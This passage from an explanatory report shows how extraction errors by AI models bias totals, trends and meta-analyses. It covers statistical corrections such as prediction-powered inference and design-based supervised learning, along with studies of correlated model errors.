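A's total is accurate partly by luck. If the true share were 1%, A would report 1.79%, because the cases it wrongly counted would outnumber the cases it missed by about five to one.

Which model is better also depends on how the results are used. Staff who plan to visit every project on the list would prefer B, because 95% of its reported cases are real, while staff who need to find as many damaged bridges as possible would prefer A.

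Extraction errors can distort comparisons between groups or years in two ways. If the model's error rates are the same across them, the errors multiply every difference by Se + Sp − 1, about 0.70 for B, so a real rise from 5% to 6% would appear as a rise from 3.69% to 4.39%. If the error rates differ, they can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose B finds 90% of flood repairs in a region that uses a template for its notices and 60% in a region that uses free text. With a true share of 5% in both, B would report 4.69% for the first region and 3.19% for the second.

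### Working back from known error rates

An agency that knows a model's sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For B this is (0.0369 − 0.002) / 0.698, or 5%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for any number of codes. It uses a table of how often the model assigns each code to records from each true code, and inverts that table to convert the reported shares to the true ones.

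In practice the agency has to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates affect the corrected share. A random sample of 1,000 notices would contain only about 50 flood repairs, so the estimate of B's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That uncertainty alone could put the corrected share anywhere from 4.2% to 6.1%.

### Adding back the average error

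A simpler correction skips the error rates. The agency has experts code a random sample, works out how far the model's answers differ from theirs on average, and adds that difference to the model's figure for the whole file:

estimate = (model's average over all N records) + (average of expert minus model in the n sampled records)

In a typical sample of 1,000 notices, B would miss 15 flood repairs and add two false ones. The experts' share would therefore be 1.3 points higher than B's, and the corrected figure would be 3.69% plus 1.3 points, or about 5%. The numbers would vary a little by chance from sample to sample.

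Angelopoulos and colleagues call the general method prediction-powered inference and extend it to medians and regressions. They note that survey statisticians call the version for averages the difference estimator, so a statistical office may already have staff who know it.

The standard error of the corrected figure is √(σ²ₑ/n + σ²ₘ/N), where σ²ₑ is the variance of the model's errors and σ²ₘ is the variance of its answers. In a very large file the second term is negligible. B's errors have a variance of 0.0169 − 0.0131², or 0.0167, so the standard error with 1,000 expert codes is √(0.0167 / 1,000), or 0.41 percentage points. The experts' codes alone would give √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.69 points. Without the model, experts would have to code about 2,840 notices to reach 0.41 points.

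With A, the standard error would be 0.44 points. Once the agency corrects the total, B's higher accuracy becomes a small advantage, because the direction of the errors no longer matters much.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on real data with conventional machine learning models. They counted how many expert labels each approach needed to answer a yes-or-no question with 95% confidence.

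| Question | Labels needed with a model | Labels needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |
| Do more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Are Californians with higher incomes more likely to have private health insurance? | 5,569 | 6,653 |

The saving on the insurance question, which used US census data, was only 16%. But in every application tested, using the model's predictions without a correction gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

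A weak model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the experts' codes alone. For a category with a true share of 5%, even a model that is right on 94% of records does this, because its errors vary more from record to record than the category itself. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's answers a weight chosen from the data. If the answers are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' codes.

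A sample of 1,000 is also small for tracking change. If the agency drew a new sample each year, the margin of error on the change between A's corrected figure and B's would be about 1.2 points, almost as large as the false fall that the correction removed. If experts coded 10,000 people a year, it would be about 0.4 points. Detailed tables need even larger samples. The Census Bureau has 570 occupation codes, so a sample of 1,000 people would contain fewer than two per code on average.

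### Samples that are selective, old or wrong

The correction assumes that the sample is a random draw from the file, that the model did not learn from the sampled records, and that the experts are right. It makes no assumption about how the model works, so it can also correct for errors in data extracted by a script or a team of clerks.

Agencies often check only the cases a model reports. For B, checkers would find that 5% of the reported flood repairs were false and would lower the published share from 3.69% to 3.50%. This correction would move the figure further from the true share, because nobody had looked for the missed cases.

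The sample need not give every record the same chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning, which replaces each record's label with

Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction based on the model's label and other known facts, Y is the expert's code, R is 1 if an expert coded the record and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the record was selected for coding. An expert-coded record with a 1 in 100 chance of selection therefore represents 100 records. An agency could check doubtful cases more often, or send every very large payment to an expert, as long as every record has some chance of selection and the agency writes down that chance.

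A fixed correction from an old sample fails when the true share changes. Suppose the share of flood repairs doubles to 10% after a wet winter. B would report 7.18%, and adding last year's correction of 1.3 points would give only about 8.5%, because the number of missed cases has doubled too. Working back from the error rates would still give 10% if B still finds the same proportion of flood repairs.

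Angelopoulos and colleagues used the error-rate method to count plankton in underwater images from 2014. Their labelled images came from 2013, when the proportion of plankton was different. Unlike the uncorrected interval, the corrected one contained the hand count. The method works only if plankton, and everything the model might mistake for it, look the same in both years. For an agency, a new form or a new way of describing flood damage could break that assumption.

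The correction also fails if the agency switches from model A to model B. The agency measured an average error of only 0.05 points for A, and adding that to B's output would give 3.74%. It can still reuse the experts' codes to measure B's error by running B on the same sample.

Expert codes are often less reliable than the correction method assumes. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated files of 50,000 records in which two coders checked a tenth and a more reliable adjudicator reviewed some of those. They estimated a regression slope whose true value was 1. Corrections that treated the coders' majority vote as the truth gave slopes that were far too low, and none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Majority voting didn't help because both coders tended to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

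The errors distorted estimates of a simple share less. In the middle of the three scenarios, where the true share was about 43%, the uncorrected model's estimate was 6 percentage points too low. A correction based on the coders' majority vote was off by only 0.1 points on average because the coders' errors mostly cancelled, but its confidence intervals were too narrow and contained the true share only 57% of the time.

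Chew, of RTI International, and Williams, of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, used the adjudicator's labels to correct the coders' labels, then used those corrected labels to correct the model's. This removed nearly all of the bias. The method can't remove the adjudicator's own bias, so an agency whose experts disagree as often as Insee's did must first decide whose labels to treat as correct.

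### Errors that don't average out

Random errors largely cancel in a large file, but a tendency that affects all the records does not. In a file of 10,000 notices, a standard 95% confidence interval around B's uncorrected share would be 3.69% plus or minus 0.37 percentage points. In a file of 2 million, it would be plus or minus 0.03 points. Both intervals exclude the true 5%, and the larger file makes the wrong figure look much more certain. A script that overlooks every amount written as "GBP" causes the same problem.

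Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

F = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The e values are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are unrelated, both models accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the rate is 5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of the open-weight models they tested. With that value for ρ, both models in this example would accept a false claim about 2.1% of the time, roughly four times the rate for unrelated errors.

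Choosing models from different companies is a common precaution. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activity another way. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

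More accurate models may share more of their remaining errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The overlap was larger between accurate models, even those from different companies.

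*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, by the formula for correlated judgements. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. Models would probably do better on an extraction task with clearer answers.

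A model's agreement with itself doesn't guarantee that its answer is correct either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and concluded that consistency is only a "conditional proxy for correctness".

In the report on Calder Council, two models might both wrongly give £3 million for the second payment because both took the running total from the same sentence. With so many possible amounts, they would be unlikely to choose the same wrong one by chance.

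Some shared errors can be detected without expert labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check misses a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so it can reveal errors but not rule them out. An agency that automatically accepts values when two models agree therefore still needs experts to check a random sample of those values. Chew and Williams recommend the same for cases on which human coders agree.

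### Studies of changed conclusions

Egami and colleagues simulated regressions on labels that a model had assigned with 90% accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on real texts from 37 labelling tasks in published social science. They had 18 models label the texts, using at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human labels and the models' labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if a model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

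The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, the smallest in about 50%, and labels chosen at random in 53%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, missed 32% of the real differences, as expected if errors shrink them. It also found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, which suggests that its errors were unevenly spread between the groups.

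Highly accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of about 93%, but the conclusions were wrong half the time.

Researchers could choose among many combinations of model and prompt, and for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this still happened for about 70% of them. An agency that tried several prompts and kept the one with the most believable trend could unintentionally mislead itself. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before seeing the results, and reporting every combination tested.

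The 31% figure probably overstates the risk for a statistical office in late 2026. The models are old by now, and they could write only 20 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. Many of the wrong conclusions also came from results near the significance threshold, where a tiny change in the estimate can reverse the finding. For an office that publishes levels, the more important result is that even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate was within 10% of the true size in only 2.7% of cases.

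Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections, which worked less well than the theory suggests. Mixing human and model labels without a correction still produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method greatly reduced this error rate but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model worked best, with about 20% of conclusions wrong.

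One likely reason is that the files were small. None had more than 10,000 texts, and the human labels could cover up to 70% of a file, which left the model little to add. An agency with 2 million records has more to gain from a correction, but it should still compare the corrected result with the result from the experts' labels alone.

### How errors change a meta-analysis

Research on data extraction by people suggests that errors in meta-analyses are common but often have limited effect. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* summarises several studies. In one, a statistician checked 42 reviews from a single Cochrane group and found errors in half. All the data-handling errors changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions. In another, three reviews of the same eight studies had error rates of 8% to 42%, yet the pooled relative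 risks differed by only 0.01 to 0.05.

A study of 27 meta-analyses had more worrying results. The researchers re-extracted data from two trials in each and counted a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations as an error. They found an error in at least one of the two trials in 63% of the meta-analyses, and 70% of those also had an error in the pooled estimate.

*Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* reports an attempt to repeat the first meta-analysis in each of ten reviews. Half could not be fully replicated, but none of the new results was meaningfully different. By the same standard, the share of meta-analyses with meaningful differences ranged from 0% to 25% across three earlier studies. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* reports that extraction errors had no statistically significant effect on key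 outcomes where researchers had checked.

A single error can dominate a pooled result. One common mistake is to record a standard error as a standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, so in a trial with 100 patients per group it is one-tenth the size. Meta-analyses usually weight each trial by one over its variance, so this mistake would make the trial's weight 100 times too large. Among eight otherwise equal trials, it would carry 93% of the total weight.

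All of these studies examined people's errors. At the same error rate, a model could do more harm if its errors all shifted the result in the same direction. The models that Li and colleagues tested mostly erred by leaving values out, and in another research programme omissions were more common when results were not significant. Suppose five trials of a drug show an effect of 0.4 and five show none, so the average is 0.20. If a model skips two of the trials with no effect, the average rises to 0.25. If it skips two trials at random, the average is as likely to fall as to rise.

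### Right totals, wrong records

A corrected total can be right while many of the records behind it are wrong. Suppose an agency uses B to decide which of 100,000 applicants qualify for a benefit, and 5,000 actually qualify. With a good validation sample, the agency could correct B's count and publish a total close to 5,000. B would still have rejected 1,500 people who qualify and accepted 190 who don't, and the correction would not identify them.

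The corrected values make no sense for individual people. If B rejects an applicant, an expert accepts them, and the chance of selection was 1 in 100, the formula gives that applicant a value of about 100 on a 0-to-1 scale. That value is right for computing the total, because the applicant stands for others whom nobody checked. Egami and colleagues intended their method for describing patterns across many documents, which they distinguish from classifying each one.

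The Veterans Affairs review required correct answers about individual contracts. A measured error rate for the "munchable" label could have helped officials estimate how many contracts they could cancel, but it would not have shown that the ceiling lift contract should be kept.

Missed cases also take much more work to find than false ones. Staff could check all 3,690 applicants B accepted and remove the 190 who don't qualify. To find the 1,500 it wrongly rejected, they would have to search all 96,310 rejected applications. Some of these people would appeal, but only if the agency told them that it had rejected them and why.
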